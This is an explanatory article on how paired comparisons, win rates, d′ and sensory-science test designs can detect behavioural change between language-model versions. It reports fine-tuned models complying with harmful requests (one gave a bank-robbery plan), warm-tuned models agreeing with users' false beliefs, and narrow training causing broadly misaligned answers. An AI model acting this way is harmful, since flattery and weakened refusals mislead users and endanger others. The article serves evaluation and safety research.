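# What paired comparisons of model versions can and cannot detect about behavioral change

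## What is a paired comparison of model versions?

In a paired comparison of model versions, someone reads two answers to the same request, one from a language model before a change and one from the model after it, and says which is better. Developers use these comparisons when deciding whether to release an update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists users' side-by-side preferences among the measurements the company takes when it tries a candidate model on a small number of users, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns. Companies also advertise the results. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that early users of its programming tool, Claude Code, preferred the new model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, roughly 70% of the time.

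That 70% is a win rate, the share of decided comparisons that one version wins. The margin is the win rate minus 50%, here 20 percentage points. The old version is the model before the change, and the new version is the model after it. The rater is whoever makes the comparison, either a person or another language model, called an LLM judge.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Versions often differ by a round of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. A language model contains billions of numerical weights that turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning adjusts these weights to make certain answers more likely. OpenAI describes two stages for ChatGPT. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model generates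 answers, a mixture of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training aimed at one behavior can change others. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. After the researchers trained it briefly on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, its reply to the same request began with a plan for the robbery. When they instead trained it equally briefly on school mathematics problems, it still refused.

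Cao and colleagues studied 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The choice of data explained much of this but not all. Between runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model still refuses harmful requests just because its training data were harmless or an earlier run of the same recipe turned out well.

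Other behaviors can change even when a model's refusal rate does not. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average over four sets of questions, and by 11 points when the user's message included a mistaken belief. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest model kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. To check whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors in the same way, the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those versions were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate,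 so the warmth was probably the cause.

Narrow training can also change behavior in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new version gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the old version. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites another experiment by Betley and others, in which training on outdated bird names made a model behave more generally as if it were in the nineteenth century. Editing a model's weights directly can also have unintended effects. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, edited ten facts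 in a model, at least one of them about Albania, and found that it then brought up Albanian and Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts.

A shift is relevant to safety when it makes the model more likely to do something that can hurt its user or somebody else. Examples include weaker refusals, more confident falsehoods, and increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. All of these are changes in how often a behavior occurs. If the old version flatters sometimes and the new version does so somewhat more often, a single answer cannot show whether anything has changed.

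### One comparison, step by step

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate their finding with a user who mentions feeling down, claims to think the Earth is flat, and asks whether it is. The original model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

In a paired comparison, a developer gives two versions of a model the same prompt and shows a rater both answers side by side, without labels. The rater picks the answer they think is better, and the developer records a win for the version that wrote it. The developer then repeats this with the next prompt.

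*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) puts the procedure in formal terms. Draw a prompt from a fixed distribution of prompts, obtain one response from each of two models, A and B, and ask a human evaluator which is preferable or whether they tie. Discard the ties. Each remaining judgment is a variable $Y$ that equals 1 if the evaluator prefers B and 0 if the evaluator prefers A, and the quantity of interest is

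$$p = \Pr(Y = 1).$$

If B is the new version, $p$ is its true win rate, and the share of wins in a finite test estimates it. Changing the prompts, the raters or the instructions to the raters defines a different $p$, so a win rate describes the two versions under the conditions of a particular test.

Discarding ties is convenient, but it removes information needed to judge how visible a change was. The paper defends the practice as a best case, since decisive judgments carry the most information about which model is ahead. But suppose raters call 80 of 100 pairs a tie and split the rest 14 to 6. With the ties discarded, the win rate is 70%, the same as if raters had found no ties and split 70 to 30.

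### Two answers from one version also differ

A model normally writes by choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same version can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. The bank-robbery and flat-Earth examples each show only one answer per version, and a second answer might have been different.

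This variation is large compared with the differences that comparisons are meant to find. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. The prompt accounted for 44% of the variance in the answers' judged utility, a model's average advantage over the others for 7.4%, its particular strength or weakness on a given prompt for 24%, and differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt for 25%. These shares imply that, on a given prompt, two answers from one model typically differ in judged utility by about two thirds as much as two answers from different models. Two versions of a single model, one round of fine-tuning apart, are probably more alike than nine separate models, so chance would account for a larger share of the difference a rater sees.

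A model's answers can vary even without random sampling. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), correctness still differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of repeated runs when models always took the most probable token. Small changes in wording had a larger effect than repetition in nearly every setting. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers were inconsistent on 6.6% of repeated samples at a moderate temperature, and on 17.2% when the researchers rephrased the question. A developer who can run 200 comparisons therefore learns more about the versions from 200 prompts than from 200 answers to a single prompt.

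### Three questions behind one click

Suppose the rater of the flat-Earth pair chooses the old version's answer. They may have objected to the falsehood, found the sympathy cloying, or liked the shorter reply. The record is the same in each case. People infer at least three different things from it: that the versions differ, that raters like the old one better, and that the new one agrees with false beliefs more often.

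A discrimination test addresses whether the versions differ. Each trial has a correct answer, such as which of three texts came from a different version than the other two. A preference test measures which version raters like better, which is a matter of taste, so it has no correct answer. To find out whether a named behavior has become more common, researchers must define the behavior and then either count it in both versions' answers or ask raters which of two answers shows more of it.

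Which version raters prefer is only loosely connected to how the versions differ. If raters who cannot see the labels choose the new version well over half the time, and nothing in the layout of the comparison favors it, the versions differ. But an even split doesn't show that they are the same, because half the raters may love the new tone and half may hate it, even though all of them could tell the two apart. And a new version that flatters slightly more can still win easily because its formatting is clearer.

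Human preferences and rubric scores diverged in a 2026 comparison of two separate systems, rather than two versions of one. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a research team's entries in a shared evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. In the first batch of comparisons, assessors favored one system on 13 of 17 topics, but the other scored higher on a rubric that measured how much of the required content each answer covered. Neither measurement was wrong, but a developer who had only the assessors' preferences would have guessed wrongly about coverage. In a second batch, with different topics and a different protocol, the preference was inconclusive when the team analyzed it by topic.

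### Sensory science

Food companies faced this problem long before AI companies did. Sensory science studies how people perceive the taste, smell, texture and look of products, using human assessors as the measuring instrument. A manufacturer that switches to a cheaper sweetener wants to know whether anyone will notice, whether customers will mind, and whether the drink has become sweeter, and the field has separate tests for these questions. ISO (2005), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, recommends paired comparison when a company has modified ingredients, processing, packaging, handling or storage. In this design, called two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), the assessor says which of two samples has more of a named quality, such as sweetness. The standard warns that finding no difference in that quality does not mean the products are the same.

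Comparing two recipes in a sensory test closely resembles comparing two model versions. A serving corresponds to a sampled answer, servings of the same recipe vary, and assessors are inconsistent. Sensory scientists can also measure the size of a difference in d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which expresses it relative to the noise in a single impression. However, ISO restricts its method to relatively homogeneous products, and a model's answers about poetry and about drug doses have far less in common than spoonfuls from one jar. Applying these methods to language models is therefore an inference from one field to another.

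### A test with twenty trials

A team might suspect that a new model version flatters users more than the old one does. To test this, it could draw 20 prompts, get one answer to each from both versions, and ask a rater which answer in each pair is more flattering. Choosing the new version counts as correct. If the rater scores 15 out of 20, where guessing would average 10, the team still needs to know whether guessing could have produced that score.

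The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. If so, each choice is a coin toss, and the number of correct choices follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. Sensory scientists add up the probabilities of the observed score and every higher score, as Christensen (2023) describes in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*.

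$$P(X \geq 15) = \sum_{i=15}^{20} \binom{20}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021$$

A rater who guessed throughout would score 15 or better about 2 times in 100, and that probability is the p-value. It is not the probability that the versions are equally flattering, which also depends on how plausible a change was before the comparison.

The test is one-sided because the team predicted the direction of the change. ISO requires testers to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before they begin. If the team had also been ready to count 15 choices of the old version as a finding, the test would be two-sided and the p-value would double to 0.041. The trials must also be independent. If 20 raters all judged the same pair of answers, the binomial formula would still give a p-value, but it would apply to those two answers and provide almost no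 evidence about the versions that produced them.

A test of this kind can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a verdict of "different" when the null hypothesis is true. Testers commonly accept a false-alarm risk of at most 5%. With 20 trials, the lowest passing score is then 15, because a guesser would score 14 or more 5.8% of the time. A miss is a failure to detect a real difference. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss, and it depends on the size of the difference. If the rater would pick the new version as more flattering 80% of the time in the long run, the 20-trial test has a power of 80%. If the rater would pick it 70% of the time, power falls to 42%. At 60%, power is 13%, so the team misses the change about seven times in eight. The average score at 60% is 12 out of 20, which a guesser equals or beats about a quarter of the time.

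## How do choices become a measured difference?

The rater in the 20-trial example picked the new version's answer as the more flattering one 15 times. The p-value of 0.021 suggests that the rater wasn't just guessing, but it doesn't measure how much more flattering the new version is. A rater who picked the new version only 53% of the time over 2,000 trials would produce a smaller p-value, about 0.004. The d′ scale measures the size of the difference, and it comes from a model of judgment that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

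### Thurstone's model

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone explained this by proposing that the person's impression of each sample's quality varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person prefers whichever sample seems better at the time.

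Applied to the flattery test, the model works like this. Reading an answer from the old version gives the rater an impression of how flattering it is, which the model treats as a number on an internal scale. These numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation measures how widely the impressions spread around their mean, and this spread is the noise. Impressions of the new version's answers have the same spread but a different mean, $\mu_{\text{new}}$. On each trial the rater gets one impression from each distribution and picks the answer with the larger one. Nobody observes the impressions. The developer sees only the choices, and uses them to work out how far apart the means are, in units of the noise:

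$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma}$$

To get from d′ to a probability, subtract the old impression from the new one. The rater picks the new version whenever the result is positive. Its mean is $\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}$, but it is noisier than a single impression, because both impressions contribute noise. When two quantities are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, even if one quantity is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is therefore $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. This puts the mean difference $d'/\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations above zero, so

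$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

The formula gives the probability of a correct choice in a 2-AFC test, but the model also works when there is no correct answer. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, pointed out that the law uses only the proportion of judgments that go the same way and needs no physical measurement of the things compared. A developer can therefore calculate a d′ for "better" as well as for "more flattering". In a preference test, a negative d′ means that raters tend to prefer the old version.

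### From a win rate to d′ and back

Reversing the formula gives $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. For a win rate of 56%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.56)$ is 0.151, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a d′ of about 0.21. In the other direction, a d′ of 1 corresponds to a win rate of $\Phi(1/1.414)$, or about 76%. Near an even split, each additional percentage point of win rate adds about 0.035 to d′.

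The 70% win rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.74. The new model's average advantage was therefore smaller than the standard deviation of individual impressions.

A d′ estimate is only as precise as the win rate it is calculated from. The rater who scored 15 out of 20 has an estimated d′ of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 (a barely perceptible difference) to 1.9 (an obvious one).

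Ties can also distort the result, because Thurstone's model doesn't include them. In the earlier example, raters called 80 of 100 pairs a tie, and discarding those ties gives a 70% win rate and a d′ of 0.74. If the raters had been forced to choose and had split the 80 evenly, the win rate would have been 54% and d′ only 0.14.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Public leaderboards usually express differences between models in another unit. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The ratings look like Elo ratings in chess, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that they come from the Bradley–Terry model, which weights old and new votes equally and treats each model as unchanging. This model gives each competitor a score $s$ and replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one:

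$$P(\text{new beats old}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two versions' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Ernst Zermelo used the model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that it can also be derived from noisy impressions like Thurstone's. If an impression is the average of many small cues, it is approximately normal, and Thurstone's formula follows. If it is the strongest of those cues, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. A rater who weighs a whole answer is perhaps closer to the first case, and one who reacts to its most striking sentence is closer to the second.

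With only two versions, it makes no difference whether a developer uses Thurstone's model or Bradley–Terry, because either can reproduce any win rate exactly. Their predictions differ slightly when one result is predicted from others. If version B beats A 76% of the time and C beats B 76% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that C will beat A 92% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 91%. Hamilton and colleagues say that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. *DashArena* (2026), which used an LLM judge to compare data dashboards from seven models and a human baseline, found the same ranking with both methods.

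Leaderboards multiply the scores by a constant to get points. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings the same way as Chatbot Arena, a gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64% when the answers do not differ in style, which is a d′ of about 0.5. Other win rates convert as follows.

| Win rate | d′ | Bradley–Terry gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.11 | 21 |
| 56% | 0.21 | 42 |
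| 60% | 0.36 | 70 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 147 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 200 |
| 92% | 1.99 | 424 |

A developer should still compare two versions directly rather than subtract their leaderboard ratings, because those ratings depend mostly on votes against other models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than the ratings implied. In one case, the better version won 65% of 229 decided votes, compared with the 55% predicted from the ratings.

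### Discriminators and guessers

An older way to describe the size of a difference is to estimate how many people notice it. The guessing model divides raters into "discriminators", who always answer correctly, and everyone else, who guesses. If $p_d$ is the share of discriminators and $p_g$ is the chance of guessing correctly, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p_c = p_g + p_d(1 - p_g).$$

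In a 2-AFC test $p_g$ is one half, so 56% correct answers would mean that 12% of raters are discriminators. This is easier to explain to a manager than a d′ of 0.21, but the percentage depends on which test the raters took. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) gives example scores from several tests used on food that all correspond to a d′ of about 1. The guessing formula converts these scores into very different shares of discriminators.

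| Test | Task | Correct out of 100 | Expected from guessing | Implied discriminators | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | Pick the stronger of two | 76 | 50 | 52% | 1.00 |
| 3-AFC | Pick the strongest of three | 64 | 33 | 46% | 1.02 |
| Duo-trio | Pick which of two matches a reference | 58 | 50 | 16% | 0.98 |
| Triangle | Pick the odd one out of three | 42 | 33 | 13% | 1.01 |

The guessing formula corrects for lucky answers but not for the difficulty of the task. In the 3-AFC test, raters know which quality to look for and only need to pick the sample where it seems strongest. In the triangle test, they must decide which two samples are most alike, and noise can easily make two samples from the same source seem further apart than two from different sources. Guessers would do equally well in both tests, so the guessing model can't explain the gap between 64 and 42. Sensory scientists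 call this gap Gridgeman's paradox, and Worch and Delcher (2013) count it against the model in *A Practical Guideline for Discrimination Testing*. Thurstone's approach uses a separate formula for each test, so the same d′ predicts both scores.

Christensen adds that it is almost never reasonable to assume that some people always notice a difference and the others never do. Jesionka, Rousseau and Ennis (2014), in *Transitioning from proportion of discriminators to a more meaningful measure of sensory difference*, recommend that researchers replace the model based on this assumption with Thurstone's.

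The guessing model might fairly describe one situation with language models, with prompts taking the place of people. If fine-tuning changed the answers to 12% of prompts so plainly that every rater chose the new version there, and left the rest unchanged so that raters had to guess, the win rate would be 56%. But a faint change in every answer could also produce a 56% win rate, and the win rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

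### What the model assumes about answers to many prompts

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2020), an industry standard for calculating d′, covers only the simplest Thurstonian model, with one dimension and equal noise. It also requires each assessor to make only one evaluation. Comparisons of model versions fit none of these conditions well.

One dimension means that a single number determines each choice. This is plausible when people judge which drink is sweeter, but judging which response is better is more complicated, because raters may care mainly about accuracy for a calculation and about style for a story. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a model on Chatbot Arena votes to predict win rates for particular kinds of prompts. It predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic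 and much worse on writing a suspenseful horror story. A single d′ for such a pair depends on the mix of prompts, and a developer could change its sign by adding more arithmetic.

The overall d′ is also not the average of the d′ values for individual prompts. If d′ is 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, the win rates are 92% and 50%. The combined win rate is 71%, which converts to a d′ of 0.79 rather than the average of 1. If d′ is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the combined win rate is 50% and the overall d′ is 0, even though raters could see a difference on every prompt.

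Equal noise means that impressions of both versions vary by the same amount. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, thought this assumption was probably safe for weights that looked identical, but doubted it for English compositions, some of which are harder to judge than others. Model answers are more like the compositions, and fine-tuning could make a version more erratic. Suppose the means are one old-version standard deviation apart, but the new version's impressions vary twice as much. The win rate is then 67% instead of 76%, and the usual formula gives a d′ of 0.63. If the means are equal, the win rate is 50% however erratic the new version is. A version that alternates between excellent and terrible answers can therefore win half its comparisons against one that is always mediocre, and a developer worried about the terrible answers could not detect them from d′.

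The noise also has more sources than it did for a single handwriting sample. It includes the rater's inconsistency, the variation between answers from one version, and the differences between prompts. Some of this variation affects both answers in a pair. A confusing prompt, for example, may make both of them worse. Thurstone allowed for such shared variation with a correlation $r$ between the two impressions. When the noise is equal, the win rate becomes

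$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives a win rate of 84%, because the shared part of the noise cancels out when the rater compares the answers. The simple formula sets $r$ to zero, so it converts that 84% to a d′ of 1.4. This overstates the distance between the versions relative to the noise in a single impression, but it still reproduces the win rate. Bakshi and colleagues estimate correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between versions of one model, depending on what they assume about unrelated models.

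The confidence interval depends on independent trials more than d′ itself does. If many comparisons share a few prompts or a single rater, an interval that ignores this will be too narrow. Even in careful tests, d′ can vary more than signal detection theory predicts. Hautus, van Hout and colleagues found this in *Observed discriminability is more variable than predicted by signal detection theory*, where they gave people drinks with different amounts of orange essence and compared four kinds of test.

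Finally, the model assumes that raters use the same internal scale, with the same amount of noise, throughout. For a group of people, Thurstone considered the normal distribution a safe assumption unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Emoji or apologies could easily split raters of chatbot answers in this way. For LLM judges, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge its own multiplier in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the same gap in quality produces consistent votes from one judge and nearly random votes from another. A developer who switches to a less noisy judge between releases will see d′ rise even if the new release changed no more than the last one did.

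### Perceived difference and harm

d′ therefore measures what particular raters perceive on particular prompts, and a product can change without people perceiving it. Linander (2018) gives the example of a food company that gets an ingredient from a new supplier, which may alter the product's chemical composition in a way people can't detect.

The same is true of text. If the new version sometimes misplaces a decimal point in the dose of a medicine, raters who don't know the right dose will see two equally clear answers, and d′ will be close to zero. Even pharmacists will not find the error if the test contains no prompts about medicine. If the new version instead opens every answer with a cheerful greeting, raters asked which answer is more cheerful will almost always pick the new version, and d′ could be 3 or more, even though the greeting harms nobody.

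A d′ of zero also does not measure how safe either version is. Thurstone's scale has no natural zero point, so a comparison shows only how far apart two versions are. If both versions flatter users to the same dangerous degree, even a perfectly run 2-AFC test for flattery will find no difference between them.

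## Which question should raters be asked?

A developer comparing answers from two model versions can ask raters several different questions, and some need far fewer trials than others to detect a difference. Detecting a difference of d′ = 0.9 takes 28 trials if raters are asked which of two answers is more flattering, but 342 if they are asked which of two answers matches a reference.

### Seven ways to ask

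Suppose the new version flatters users more than the old one does. A 2-AFC rater picks the more flattering of two answers, one from each version, and a 3-AFC rater picks the most flattering of three, two from the old version and one from the new. Both tests require only that the rater find the strongest impression. In 3-AFC, the new version's answer has to beat both of the others, so the probability of a correct choice is

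$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z-d')\,\Phi(z)^2\,dz,$$

where $\varphi(z-d')$ is the probability density of the new answer's impression at the value $z$, and $\Phi(z)^2$ is the probability that both old answers fall below it. If d′ is 0.9, the rater is right 60% of the time.

Three other designs do not tell the rater which quality to look for. In a triangle test, the rater picks the odd one out of the same three answers. In a duo-trio test, the rater says which of two answers matches a reference answer from the old version. In a tetrad test, the rater sorts four answers, two from each version, into two pairs. A rater who guesses gets the tetrad test right a third of the time, because four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways.

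Without a named quality, raters have to compare the distances between answers, and the duo-trio formula shows why this is harder than finding the strongest impression:

$$P = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \quad q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{6}}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the new answer seems more flattering than the old answer beside it, and $q$ is the probability that the reference lies below the midpoint between them. The rater is right if both are true or both are false. With a d′ of 0.9, $p$ is 74% and $q$ is 64%, but $P$, the probability that the rater is right, is only 57%.

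In a same-different test, the rater reads two answers and says whether they came from one version or two. In an A-not-A test, the rater first gets to know the old version ("A"), then reads one answer at a time and says whether it is A. These two designs have no fixed guessing rate, because each rater decides how large a difference has to be before it counts. Suppose a same-different rater says "different" whenever two impressions are more than $\tau$ apart, measured in units of the noise. Then

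$$P(\text{"different"} \mid \text{same}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{"different"} \mid \text{different}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'-\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d'-\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With a d′ of 0.9, a cautious rater whose $\tau$ is 1.5 says "different" for 38% of the pairs that really are different and 29% of those that are not. A rater whose $\tau$ is 0.5 says it for 77% and 72%. The two raters are equally good at telling the versions apart but differ in what Christensen calls response bias, so a developer who shows raters only mixed pairs cannot interpret their judgments. In the A-not-A test, a developer removes this bias by calculating d′ as $\Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$, where $H$ and $F$ are the shares of new and old answers, respectively, that the rater calls "not A".

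### Missing the odd sample but finding the strongest

Gridgeman's paradox is the gap between scores on the triangle test, in which people look for the odd sample among three, and the 3-AFC test, in which they pick the strongest. The gap is more surprising when the same people take both tests, because those who have just failed to find the odd sample can still pick the strongest of the same three more often than chance. Sensory scientists called this the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators.

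J. E. R. Frijters, a researcher on taste and smell, resolved it in 1979 by pointing out that the two instructions lead raters to use different decision rules. Suppose the two old answers strike a rater as 0.1 and 1.2 on a scale of flattery, and the new answer as 1.5. Asked for the most flattering answer, the rater correctly picks the new one. If the question is which answer is the odd one out, the rater perceives the answers just as well but wrongly picks the one at 0.1, because 1.2 and 1.5 are closer together.

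Thurstone's model also predicts how often this should happen. When d′ is 0.9, a rater picks the wrong answer as the odd one in 60% of triangle trials. In 43% of those failed trials, the new version's answer still made the strongest impression, compared with the 33% expected if the rater had perceived no difference.

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested the explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in a scented chemical and, on separate occasions, picked the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. At the lowest concentration, two groups identified the odd strip 54% and 57% of the time. They identified the strongest strip 80% of the time and the weakest 91%. Converting these scores to d′ with the appropriate formulas removed most of the gap, giving estimates of 1.66 and 1.84 for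 the odd strip, 1.63 for the strongest and 2.28 for the weakest. Over all six concentrations, d′ changed with concentration at about the same rate for all three questions, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

### The cost in trials

Since d′ stays the same while the scores change, a developer can calculate how many trials each test needs to detect the same difference. Christensen gives 297 trials for the triangle test at a d′ of 0.9, with a one-sided false-alarm risk of 5% and a power of 80%. The same exact binomial method gives the other figures below.

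| Test | Expected from guessing | Correct when d′ = 0.9 | Trials | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-AFC | 33% | 60% | 23 | 69 |
| 2-AFC | 50% | 74% | 28 | 56 |
| Tetrad | 33% | 47% | 87 | 348 |
| Triangle | 33% | 40% | 297 | 891 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 57% | 342 | 1,026 |

A common shortcut, the normal approximation, gives slightly lower numbers: 26 for 2-AFC, 291 for the triangle test and about 330 for duo-trio.

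The gap between the two tests widens as the difference between versions shrinks. Halving d′ to 0.45 raises the number of trials needed from about 26 to 98 for 2-AFC, but from about 291 to 4,100 for the triangle test. This is because a slight increase in flattery always helps the 2-AFC rater, but helps the triangle rater only when the new answer already seemed more flattering than the old ones. When it seemed less flattering, the increase makes it more like the old ones and harder to pick out. For small differences, these opposing effects on the triangle rater nearly cancel. A triangle test is therefore a poor way to look for a subtle change, even though it seems the natural choice when nobody knows what has changed.

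### Naming the quality in advance

2-AFC is so efficient because raters are told what to look for. If raters compare the versions on flattery but fine-tuning has made the new version more likely to invent citations, they will split about evenly, and the team will learn nothing about the citations. In the triangle test, the assessor can use any difference, and the experimenter can still mark the choice right or wrong, knowing where each sample came from. Frijters lists this as an advantage of the test.

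A team that doesn't know which quality will change could ask about several. With ten questions about each pair of answers, and a false-alarm risk of 0.5% per question to keep the total within 5%, about 50 pairs would be enough to detect a d′ of 0.9 in any one quality with 80% power. That is far fewer than 297 triangles, but it doesn't help if the change is in a quality the team didn't think to ask about.

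Another argument for leaving the quality unnamed is realism. O'Mahony (2013), in *The Tetrad Test*, points out that when people eat in normal conditions, nobody tells them which attribute to attend to. The same is true of people who use a chatbot at home. A test that names the quality measures what raters can detect once alerted to it, which is useful to a safety team but is not what ordinary users will notice.

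Raters can sometimes find the quality themselves. In *Tetrads, triads and pairs*, Zhong, O'Mahony and colleagues (2015) had assessors work out how two drinks differed before the test. This turned what would have been a triangle test into a 3-AFC test on a quality the assessors had chosen. These self-specified 2-AFC and 3-AFC tests were more powerful than the tetrad test, which was more powerful than the triangle test.

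Pope and colleagues do something similar for language models, with models as the raters. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and describes how the two versions seem to differ. A second model then reads other answers one at a time, with no label showing which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers tested this on differences they created by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, the method identified the persona from at least one set of prompts that weren't about the persona, and on average from 65% of such sets.

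The scores from this method can be read as 2-AFC results. Pope and colleagues report an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one version fits the description better than a randomly chosen answer from the other. When they compared a small Llama model with a copy trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the average AUC on one set of prompts was 0.74, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. When they edited a few facts in a model, the average was 0.63, or a d′ of about 0.45. These averages probably overestimate the overall change, because they cover only the descriptions that passed a significance test (108 of 135 for the reasoning model and 41 of 135 for the edited one). But the procedure addresses the main weakness of 2-AFC, provided the answers used to find a difference are not used again to test it.

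### Asking which one is better

Asking for a preference seems to be as efficient as 2-AFC, without the need to name the quality that changed. Raters pick the answer they like most, and if their liking depends on that quality, they are in effect picking the answer that gives the strongest or weakest impression of it.

An experiment with water supports this idea. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity*, MacRae and Geelhoed (1992) gave people three samples, two of distilled water and one of tap water. People preferred the tap water significantly more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out. The guessing model cannot explain this result. Under that model, people who notice no difference choose at random, and those who notice one may still disagree about which water is nicer, so preference should never do better than oddity.

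Some researchers took the result to mean that people are more sensitive when they judge what they like. Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, repeated the experiment with extra conditions and found that the original advantage came from the decision rule. In two of the new conditions, the preference task had the same decision structure as the oddity task, and people did no better on it than on the oddity task. All the data fitted a model in which everyone had the same sensitivity (d′) and 25% of people preferred distilled water.

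Asking for a preference is therefore a good way to detect a difference when raters must choose and most of them prefer the same thing. With a d′ of 0.9 and a quarter of the raters holding the opposite preference, the statistical model predicts that people would choose the tap water as the best of three 49% of the time, whereas they would answer the triangle test correctly 40% of the time. If 42% held the opposite preference, asking for a preference would have no advantage over the triangle test. The usual side-by-side vote on two model answers already forces a choice, so whether it detects a change depends mainly on how much raters agree that the change is better or worse. Text also has more qualities to like or dislike than water does, so a change in flattery may have little influence on the vote.

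### Does a fourth sample add noise?

The tetrad test is an alternative for developers who can't name the quality and don't want to rely on preferences. According to O'Mahony, food researchers knew of it for years but seldom used it until Ennis and Jesionka calculated its power. The objection is that Thurstone's model assumes reading four samples is no more confusing than reading three, when in practice raters may tire or forget the first sample by the time they reach the last.

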